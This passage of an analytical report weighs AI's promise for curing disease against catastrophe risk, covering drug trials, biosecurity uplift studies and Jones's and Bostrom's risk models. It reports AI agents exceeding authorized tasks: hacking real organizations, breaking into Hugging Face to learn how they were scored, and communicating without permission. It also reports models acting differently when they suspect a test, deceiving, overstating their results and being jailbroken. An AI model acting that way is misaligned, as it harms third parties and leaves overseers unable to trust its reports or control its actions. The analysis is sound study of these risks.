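That is still far below 39%. For suspicion to explain the whole improvement, Mythos 5.2 would need to have suspected a test in about 92% of scenarios (0.031 / 0.08 ≈ 39%), even if Mythos 5 never held back for the same reason. There is some evidence for a rate that high. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. But considering the possibility is weaker than acting on it, and the institute used a different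 test. Better training probably accounts for most of the drop, though these figures aren't enough to prove it.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the same institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

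Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Human error played a large part and, as at Chernobyl, the result didn't require anyone to intend it. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected the exercise to the real internet.

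Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is reassuring evidence that such events are rare, although most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything. An earlier, much smaller search had also missed one of the four cases, and the larger one relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first pass picked out.

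OpenAI had a more alarming failure in July 2026, when agents taking part in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored, which is close to the desire for reward that Christiano predicted in 2023. Their behavior is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals. But it is also very different from a plan to kill anyone, and about 500 of the agents did not join the attack.

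Two months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. A newer model isn't always more obedient, but OpenAI found the fault before releasing this one.

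### When the person giving orders means harm

Suppose training works perfectly and AI does exactly what its user asks. That would suit Nielsen's cultist very well.

Andreessen accepts this. Of the five dangers he discusses, the only one he believes in is that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He answers that making a bioweapon is already a crime, and that governments should use AI for defense, including against biological attack. Criminal law won't deter someone who wants the world to end, so protection would depend mostly on defense. He also says that nobody can restrict AI as governments restrict plutonium, because it is only math and code. But that makes the problem harder, since the scarcity of plutonium and similar materials is much of what has limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

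Zador and LeCun concede in Scientific American that people will almost certainly turn AI into weapons, and that at worst armies of superintelligent robots might fight World War III. They stress that humans would still command these robots, which is meant to make a robot takeover seem unlikely. But even if every robot obeyed its orders, such a war could easily cause mass death, which this report counts as a catastrophe.

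So a safe AI has to refuse some requests. Zador and LeCun mention Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. A robot that followed this law would be safe partly because it would disobey orders to hurt people. AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this can conflict with making them useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that the company adds for customers. Of the models tested, it had the highest rate of helping with legitimate and dual-use security work and the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests.

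Users can also get around refusals with carefully written requests, known as jailbreaks. Pope and Belrose don't regard these as evidence that AI is hard to control, because someone who jailbreaks an AI is controlling it. They are right, but the AI is still dangerous if the person controlling it is the cultist.

Anthropic therefore doesn't rely on the model's disposition alone. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against the misuse of biology. Organizations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, which has those safeguards relaxed. The people most likely to find cures can get the less restricted version, so safety depends partly on how well Anthropic chooses which organizations to approve.

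### How low the risk could be

None of these models is strong enough to deliver the cures, so their failures don't measure P(D|C), the chance of catastrophe if AI is strong enough to deliver them. But the failures do affect how confident anyone should be about that chance. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because the cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain.

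Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives the reasons for the rating. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behavior. It bases this partly on experience with earlier models and partly on its own alignment tests. It also lists reasons it might be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Both problems would matter more for an AI powerful enough to cure aging.

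It would take an enormous number of tests to establish a low P(D|C) from good behavior alone. Suppose that such an AI carries out a million tasks in which disobedience could lead to catastrophe, and that failures are independent of one another. To keep the total risk to about 5%, the chance of a catastrophic failure on each task can be no more than about:

0.05 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 20 million.

To be 95% confident of a rate that low, testers would need about 60 million realistic trials without a single failure.

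However, people would presumably catch most failures before they became catastrophes. If they stopped 999 out of every 1,000, the AI could fail as often as once in 20,000 tasks, and a company could run the roughly 60,000 clean trials needed. But the trials would be informative only if the AI behaved the same way in them as in real work, and the suspicion of being tested influences the choices of Anthropic's latest model more often than it influenced those of earlier models.

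The 2026 record is therefore compatible with a P(D|C) of 6%, but it gives no strong reason to prefer that figure to the roughly 30% that Christiano's forecast implies. The record is harder to reconcile with the 1% that Pope and Belrose proposed in 2023, since much weaker AI has already led Anthropic to raise its own assessment of the risk. The optimist's 6% also has to cover deliberate misuse, which more obedient AI would not prevent and might make easier.

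## Views that doubt the cures, with or without the danger

Some critics doubt that AI will cure aging and disease. They argue that medicine is slow mainly because experiments on living things take time, money and permission, and that a smarter researcher would still have to wait for the results. They disagree about what this means for safety. Some expect the same obstacles to keep AI from doing catastrophic harm, while others think AI could cause a catastrophe in far less time than a clinical trial takes.

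### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they point out that a new AI method has little effect until companies build products from it and people learn to use them. Those steps take time even when the methods improve suddenly. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings and their workers' jobs around it.

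Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the problem. Discovery is also limited because learning new things about people often requires experiments on people, such as drug trials, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies should not let anyone expand these quickly for the sake of AI.

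Narayanan and Kapoor doubt catastrophe for similar reasons. They accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, but they think people can decide how much power to give it. In one thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips. They reply that such a system would have failed much easier tests first. If it stole paperclips when someone sent it to the store, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. Astronomers faced this kind of uncertainty in 2025, when they briefly gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032.

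These beliefs are consistent, because slow institutions are a reason to doubt that either cures or catastrophe will come soon. Anyone who holds them rejects Amodei's timetable but can still expect cures later. AI could transform medicine over several decades, though most people who are old today would die before it did.

The events of 2026 count somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's view of safety. They expect risks to come mainly from AI's use in the world, after organizations have learned to trust it. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so nobody had yet trusted them with anything important. But the damage was limited and people found out, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, and a government at war may hand power to AI much sooner than a hospital would.

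### Kelly's argument against thinkism

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine Wired, made a blunter argument years earlier. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, in 2045, and says "not much" would happen the next day. He uses the word *thinkism* for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every paper ever written, because the papers don't contain enough data. Someone would have to do experiments, which take time because cells live at their own pace.

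An AI might get around this by simulating the cell. Kelly replies in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that a simulation can run faster than what it simulates only by leaving something out, and that researchers need a real experiment to find out whether the missing part mattered. He thinks simulations will help them choose which experiments to run.

Kelly is right that nobody will think their way to a cure overnight, and Amodei agrees. They disagree about how much of the present delay is unavoidable, and Kelly gives no estimate.

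His conclusion about safety is weaker. He ends *Thinkism* by telling readers they "can relax", and in 2017 he compared superhuman AI to an asteroid strike, a remote threat that deserves some preparation but shouldn't guide policy. The slowness of experiments supports this conclusion only if causing a disaster would take about as many experiments as finding a cure. He also gives other reasons, including doubts that intelligence can grow without limit.

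### The argument from missing data

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller is as skeptical as Kelly about quick cures, but he considers superintelligence a grave danger. He argues that chatbots and image generators work well because their makers trained them on billions of real sentences and pictures, not on books about writing and painting. Researchers have nothing comparable for the human body, since scientific papers describe bodies as art criticism describes paintings. To predict what a treatment would do to aging, an AI would need detailed molecular measurements from huge numbers of people of different ages, ancestries and states of health, and medical privacy makes these hard to collect.

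Miller also argues that feedback is much scarcer for aging drugs than for chatbots. Companies improve chatbots by asking people to rate the answers, and someone who takes 10 seconds over each rating can supply 2,880 in an eight-hour day. A volunteer in a 20-year trial of an aging drug supplies one final result.

Transformer's *Why AI Won't Cure Cancer Anytime Soon* (2026) supports Miller on the state of the data. AlphaFold learned from a large, clean collection of protein shapes that scientists had measured over decades, and no such collection exists for cancer. Measuring a cell's contents kills it, so a biopsy shows a tumor at one moment but not how it changes. Much of the older data is in paper notebooks or on floppy disks, and the people who collected it often failed to record something important.

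When Miller made his case online, someone replied that a superintelligence could produce the missing data itself by running trillions of tests on tissue in tiny devices and studying animals with short life cycles, such as zebrafish bred to develop cancer within weeks. Miller called this wildly speculative, but a modest version is already happening. Transformer reports that a growing number of biotechnology companies run large-scale laboratory experiments to create training data for AI. The harder problem is that animals and tissue samples are poor guides to people. The physician Emilia Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that more than 90% of the treatments that cure cancer in mice do nothing useful in humans.

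Miller also asks for more than a cure requires. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone could explain how it relieved pain. An AI could find useful drugs without a complete model of the body, although it would have to test them to learn which worked.

### Whether medicine lacks intelligence

Javorsky goes further than Miller and says that medicine isn't short of intelligence. Universities already train more scientists than laboratories can support, and new treatments haven't increased in step with research. She illustrated this with a claim that medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days, but the Center for Humane Technology later added a correction saying that the paper behind this figure doesn't explain where it came from. OpenAI gives a better figure: the cost of developing a drug roughly doubles every nine years. This has happened while researchers were getting much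 better computers and much more data.

Some of the obstacles Javorsky describes are financial. A new antibiotic can do well in trials and still never reach patients, because doctors would reserve it for infections that resist older drugs, and a company can't make much money from a drug that doctors rarely prescribe. An AI that designed more antibiotics would not fix this. She also points out that the $540 billion companies expect to spend in 2026 on building superintelligence and its infrastructure is 75 times the $7.2 billion budget of the US National Cancer Institute. The comparison is less meaningful than it looks, because few of the investors paying for data centers would otherwise give the money to cancer research.

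In *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype*, Huffington (2026) adds that how people eat, sleep and exercise accounts for an estimated 80% of chronic disease and early death. She argues that AI can't cure all disease if it ignores how people live. But medicine can change behavior too, as drugs that reduce appetite have shown.

Tristan Harris, who interviewed Javorsky for the podcast, shares this skepticism but also fears AI. He calls superintelligence a "genie" that won't deliver the promised treatments, and he says AI models already deceive people, hack computers and disobey commands to shut down. Like Javorsky, he puts his hopes for medicine in narrow tools.

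### The record of AI-designed drugs

If these critics are right, AI should have shortened the search for new drugs much more than it shortened testing them. The best example so far is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease that usually kills within a few years. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. It went from choosing the protein to having a molecule ready for formal safety studies in about 18 months, which commonly takes three years or more.

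In human trials, phase I mainly tests a drug's safety, phase II tests for signs that it works, and phase III tests whether it works in a large group. In rentosertib's phase II trial, 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 milliliters more at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. This is encouraging, but only 18 patients took that dose and 17 took the placebo.

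Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced the drug's Phase III trial in July, and Insilico Medicine (2026) reported in September that its first patient had taken a dose. By then, more than four and a half years had passed since people first took the drug. AI may have saved a couple of years at the beginning, but the trials have already lasted much longer.

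Another drug for the same disease, admilparant, shows why phase III takes so long. Johnson (2026), in *ALOFT-IPF*, reports that the drug's maker, Bristol Myers Squibb, tested it on about 1,255 people for 52 weeks. That is nearly 18 times as many patients as in rentosertib's phase II trial, for more than four times as long. The lower dose met the trial's main goal but a dose twice as large fell short of statistical significance, which probably no one could have predicted by reasoning alone.

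Other results are mixed. In 2025 Recursion dropped a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. That December, Takeda reported phase III success for zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists had found with the help of physics simulations and machine learning. Whether AI "discovered" zasocitinib depends on how much credit one gives the software. Transformer wrote in August 2026 that no drug labeled as an AI discovery had reached the market.

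The best attempt to count successes is from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* They found that 21 of 24 such drugs had passed phase I, which is much better than usual, and that 4 of 10 had passed phase II, which is about average. If these drugs then do as well in phase III as others do, where about 58% succeed, the chance of getting through all three phases is:

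0.875 × 0.4 × 0.58 ≈ 0.20.

The usual success rate is about 10%, so AI may have doubled a drug's chances. But the whole improvement comes from phase I, and 4 successes out of 10 could easily reflect a true rate of 20% or 70%. So far AI seems to help chemists make safer molecules, but not to make anyone much better at predicting which ones will help patients.

### How much time better drugs would save

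Amodei expects AI to improve enough to change this. In an interview with Patel, he suggested that a trial might take one year if AI designs better drugs. The geneticist Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), objects that he confuses how often trials succeed with how long they take. A better drug is more likely to pass, but the company still has to recruit patients, ship the drug to hospitals and wait for results.

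An example shows how much depends on the waiting. Suppose that 500 new drugs enter trials every year, that 10% succeed, and that success takes 8 years. Patients then get 50 new drugs a year. Now suppose that AI raises the success rate to 50% but trials take as long as before. The better drugs start to arrive only after 8 years, so the total for the first 10 years is:

8 × 50 + 2 × 250 = 900 drugs.

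That is 18 years of progress at the old rate. If AI also cut the new trials to 2 years, the better drugs would arrive for 8 of the 10 years, alongside the drugs that were already in the old trials:

8 × 50 + 8 × 250 = 2,400 drugs.

That is 48 years of progress, close to the low end of Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years. So his forecast isn't absurd, but it requires much faster trials as well as much better drugs, unless far more drugs enter trials or each new drug does as much good as several of today's.

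Better drugs would shorten some trials. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Amodei is right about this much when he argues that trials are long because most drugs barely work. A larger effect helps most where the benefit appears quickly, as it did with the COVID vaccines, because people who caught COVID usually had symptoms within days. Showing that a drug prevents dementia 15 years later takes 15 years, however well the drug works.

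Teslo's example is osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile in old age. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs unusually well on rats, so nearly 84% of those that reach phase III succeed. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage trials, although Amodei might expect such a success rate to draw many companies in. Fractures are rare enough that a company must follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. The trials were still too expensive for better predictions to bring more treatments.

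One remedy is a *surrogate endpoint*, something doctors can measure early that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. Bone density can stand in for fractures, but getting regulators to accept it took 12 years. For aging, a good surrogate would matter more than almost any drug, because without one a company would have to follow many people for decades. AI could help find a surrogate, though researchers would have to check it against data from long human studies. Regulators could also ask for less proof. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom health law center, warns that this could shift unresolved risks onto patients.

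### A test without patients

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, thinks this kind of reasoning will soon be out of date. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting systems will invalidate today's claims about what AI can't do.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested something close to the first step. It asked two models to invent an AI training method that worked as well as a recent one designed by humans, which they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the method.

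This is a setback for people who expect AI to take over AI research within months. It is also awkward for Kelly and Javorsky. The models could run their experiments on a computer, without waiting for cells to grow or for a regulator's approval. They failed anyway, so they presumably lacked good ideas or judgment. Intelligence can still be a bottleneck, and smarter AI would help wherever it is. But this was a single task, and Alpöge and Claude completed their proof of the Riemann hypothesis the following month, so neither side should draw strong conclusions from this result.

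### The charge in reverse

Miller and Harris say that superintelligence won't be able to cure cancer any time soon, yet they fear that it could destroy us. They seem open to the opposite of the usual complaint, since an optimist might ask how AI can be strong enough to cause disaster if it is too weak for medicine.

Critics can consistently doubt the cures whether they think the danger is high or low. In the test at the start of this report, the chance of the cures sets a minimum for the chance of AI strong enough to deliver them, but no maximum. Someone who gives the cures a 5% chance within 30 years can still be almost certain that very strong AI will arrive, and can expect slow trials to hold up the cures for those years. Kelly's doubts about the cures therefore don't, on their own, give him a reason to worry less about the danger.

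As with the optimists, whether these critics are consistent depends on their reasons. Critics who say that trials take years and that companies won't pay for them can consistently fear the danger, because an attacker, or an AI trying to escape control, wouldn't face those obstacles. But a critic who says that AI can't understand the human body because the data don't exist has to apply this to weapons too. If missing data will stop AI from predicting what a new drug does to people, it should also stop AI from predicting exactly what a new virus would do to them.

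Even this inconsistency is partial, because causing harm generally takes less knowledge than healing. A cancer drug has to kill the tumor and leave everything else working, whereas a poison only has to stop one vital function. The dangers Harris mentions also involve deceiving people and breaking into computers, which have little to do with biology. AI companies have billions of examples of human conversation and computer code, so by Miller's account of why AI succeeds, it ought to be much better at deception and hacking than at medicine.

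The position gets harder to defend over longer periods. An AI that could take control of the world could also take control of laboratories and collect whatever data it was missing. It might not try to cure cancer, but someone who fears a takeover can't easily maintain that it would never be able to. The more careful claim is that the danger would come first, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

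### Whether the same obstacles slow an attack

A company with a new drug needs volunteers, hospitals, regulators and someone to pay, while an attacker needs none of these. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) had discussed their claim that AI is a normal technology. By their account, he agreed with them about jobs and growth but not about safety. They reply that they never meant slow adoption to be a protection against misuse, and that they rely instead on society's ability to defend itself. Their view that neither the cures nor the danger is near therefore depends on two separate arguments, and the one about medicine could be right even if the one about safety is wrong.

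An attacker can also tolerate failure far better than a drug company can. Suppose that each attempt at some kind of attack has a 1% chance of success. After 100 independent attempts by different people, the chance that at least one has succeeded is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

No regulator would approve a treatment that worked once in 100 tries. But failed attacks alert the police and teach defenders what to look for, so later attempts would probably get harder.

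People trying to make biological weapons still face some of the obstacles that slow down medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker needs materials, specialized equipment and *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. Each of these gives governments a chance to intervene, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Kelly's argument is reassuring here, because an attacker can't succeed by thinking alone either.

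In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier studies of whether AI makes people better at harmful tasks and found that most were too small or had no proper control group. They recommend dividing the performance of people with AI by that of people without it, so that a ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. They suggest that studies should at least be large enough to detect a ratio of 5.

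The research group Active Site ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices to do biology lab work with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The ratio of these success rates is about 0.8, but with so few successes it could easily have come out above 1. People with AI did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. Pooling the data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

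AI helped much more in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), a study in which novices answered difficult biology questions on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The two studies suggest that AI from that period could supply a lot of knowledge but not much manual skill.

This is reassuring about novices using the AI of 2025, but less so about trained biologists, who already have the manual skill, or about the much stronger models that companies have released since. The reassurance also may not last, because Amodei's virtual biologist is supposed to run experiments by directing robots. An AI that could do that for a cancer researcher could do it for an attacker who got past its safeguards. According to Transformer, robots still struggle with most laboratory work, which delays both cures and attacks. Anyone who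 expects the cures within a decade has to assume that this obstacle will mostly disappear.

### Cyberattack

Computer attacks face almost none of the obstacles that Kelly describes. An attacker can test a program on a copy of the target system, see in seconds whether it works, and try again thousands of times. The materials cost next to nothing. If AI is going to do harm long before it cures anything, that harm would probably appear first in computer attacks.

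Events in 2026 fit that expectation. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* lists a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. That year, the leading drug designed by generative AI got as far as the first patient in its phase III trial.

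None of these incidents came close to mass death or a permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor add that programs have for years been better than people at finding security flaws, and that defenders have benefited because they can search their own systems first. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, but it recovered without governments restricting access to computers. They expect AI to upset the balance between attackers and defenders again for a time, and they see a real risk to schools, hospitals and power grids because nobody has paid to defend them properly.

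But a defense also has to spread before it protects anyone. An AI can find a flaw in a hospital's software very quickly, but getting every hospital to install the repair requires money, staff and permission. Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of how technology spreads implies that defenders should be slower than attackers. They partly concede this when they write that the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking that good defenses require. They still prefer building defenses to controlling AI companies, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones and people could soon use them to get around any restriction.

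Lawfare reports that after the US government learned what Anthropic's Mythos model could do, White House adviser Kevin Hassett called for a system like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which companies would have to prove a model safe before releasing it. Such a rule would slow the release of dangerous AI in some of the same ways that drug regulation slows the release of drugs. It would not cover models still being tested inside a company, as OpenAI's agents were when they reached Hugging Face.

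## The view that the cures and the danger are both large

Some people expect AI both to cure disease and to be dangerous because they think it will be extremely capable. In *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, the economist Charles Jones says many AI developers and investors now talk this way. They say AI could matter more than electricity or the internet, but could also be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

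People who hold this view have to explain why anyone should build AI this dangerous, but they don't have to explain how it could be strong enough to produce the cures and too weak to do harm.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei has written at length about both the cures and the danger. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on risk, repeats the definition of powerful AI from his 2024 essay on benefits, including the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He mostly described the geniuses as researchers in 2024, but in 2026 he asks readers to think of them as a foreign power.

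Amodei imagines a country of 50 million people appearing around 2027, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as we do. A national security adviser would want to know whether the country was hostile and whether terrorists could hire its citizens. Even if the geniuses followed orders, a dictator or a company might use them to seize power. If they only traded peacefully, they might still put huge numbers of people out of work or invent things faster than society could adjust. Amodei thinks a competent official would call the country "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century".

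The AI has the same capabilities in both essays, so the outcome depends on its disposition and on who controls it. Amodei thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and he rejects two confident answers about whether it would. The first, which he attributes to LeCun, is that AI won't do anything dangerous because companies train it to do as people ask. He replies that AI systems have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated. The second is that training will inevitably make AI seek power. He thinks this view mistakes a vague argument about incentives for proof, and that models pick up many humanlike motives from their training text, not a single narrow goal.

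That is only partly reassuring, because a model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel, or conclude that it is in a video game and can win by killing all the other players. Like Soares, Amodei expects AI to behave more coherently as it takes on longer tasks. He thinks some of this behavior could be destructive, and that people can take the danger seriously without a precise account of how it would happen.

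In his 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that many of the benefits seem inevitable, because market forces will deliver them unless the risks prevent it, but that the risks depend heavily on what people do. His 2026 essay proposes that companies study their models and shape the models' character, that laws require companies to disclose what they find, and that democracies keep advanced chips from authoritarian countries. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

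This is why the charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to Amodei. The optimist in the earlier test could allow at most about a 6% chance of catastrophe, given AI strong enough to produce the cures. Amodei gives no such figure, and his hope of safety depends on people doing a great deal of work, which they may not do.

His main argument in 2026 for going ahead is that stopping or even substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable", not that the cures are worth the danger. He argues that if one company stopped, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He sees no way to enforce an agreement with them. If he is right, the danger is coming anyway and the only choice is who builds the AI.

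This is a forecast about governments from the head of a company that would lose a great deal if they stopped. He also qualifies it. He thinks withholding chips could hold authoritarian countries back for a few years, which democracies could spend building AI more carefully, so he must think some slowing is possible. He adds that much stronger measures may eventually be justified if people find clearer evidence of imminent danger. He wrote this about six months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

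Someone who thinks people could stop developing AI needs a different reason to continue, and the obvious one is the size of the benefits. Jones and Bostrom have both tried to calculate how much risk those benefits would justify.

### Jones's calculation

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, observes that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence if it is also able to transform living standards. He then asks how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for those benefits.

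In his first model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society should keep going as long as another year of growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. It should therefore stop when:

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk = 0.10 / 0.01 = 10.

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or about 6 times average consumption, judging by standard estimates of what people will pay to avoid a risk of death. The multiple rises as people get richer, because they already have most of what they want to buy and would rather have more time.

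The answer depends almost entirely on how fast the multiple rises. Economists use γ (gamma) for how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption does them the same good whether they are poor or rich. The multiple reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, the multiple reaches 10 after consumption has grown by 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not start at all, because 0.10 / 0.02 is only 5 and the multiple is already 6. Jones says he made up the yearly risks to show how sensitive the answer is.

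His second model adds longer lives. AI now carries a single risk of killing everyone at the start, and the survivors get faster growth and perhaps a lower death rate. With γ at 2, a year of life at c times today's consumption is worth 7 − 1/c. This is 6 today, and it can never exceed 7 however rich people become. Let m be the yearly death rate and g the growth rate, and suppose that people's future counts for 1% less with each year that passes, apart from the chance of dying. The value of the whole future is then proportional to:

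U = 7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g).

Without AI, Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year and consumption grows by 2%. With AI, it grows by 10%:

- no AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325
- AI that makes people richer: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 ≈ 341.7
- AI that also halves the death rate: 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 ≈ 458

The risk is worth taking if the chance of survival times the value with AI is more than 325, the value without AI. If AI raises only wealth, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or about 4.9%. If it also lengthens life, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/458, or about 29%.

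Even infinite wealth, delivered at once, would raise the 4.9% only to 7.1%. Wealth can make a year of life at most a sixth better than it is today, but the cures add years of life, and extinction takes years away.

By this standard, the optimist's risk of about 6% would be too high to accept for riches but well worth accepting for the cures. The risk of more than 30% that Christiano's forecast implies would be slightly too high even for the cures. So two people who share all of Jones's values could still disagree about whether to build the AI.

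In this model, people who care more about future generations accept less risk if AI only makes people richer, but not if it lengthens lives, because future generations would live longer too. When Jones gives the future much more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth falls to 3.1% without longer lives and rises to about 91% with them. The 91% figure depends partly on the assumption that people would keep having children at the same rate, so the population would grow faster. In a simpler example without that assumption, he finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

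Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse than that, and he acknowledges that they would accept less risk. He leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) added a pause to the model. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden reported that a pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

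### Bostrom's calculation

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people alive now. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, which critics often use.

He estimates that people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it has a chance x of killing everyone immediately. Launching then raises life expectancy if:

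(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%.

This figure depends on a nearly complete cure for aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The calculation also gives the thousandth year of life the same weight as the next one. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and he makes some allowance for this in later versions.

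The 97% also compares launching now with never launching, although people could wait and make the AI safer first. So Bostrom asks how long they should wait. Let p be the chance of catastrophe today and r the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The best time to wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

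Suppose the risk is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, which makes r about 0.105:

t = (1/0.105) × ln(0.2 × 0.130 / 0.0243) ≈ 0.67 years, or 8 months.

By then the risk has fallen only to about 19%. Waiting longer isn't worth it on these assumptions, because another year of research would lower the risk by less than two percentage points, while 2.5% of people would die of other causes. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also gives results for other assumptions. If people value each year of life 3% less than the one before, the best wait rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. If, in addition, life after the launch would be twice as good, it is best to launch immediately.

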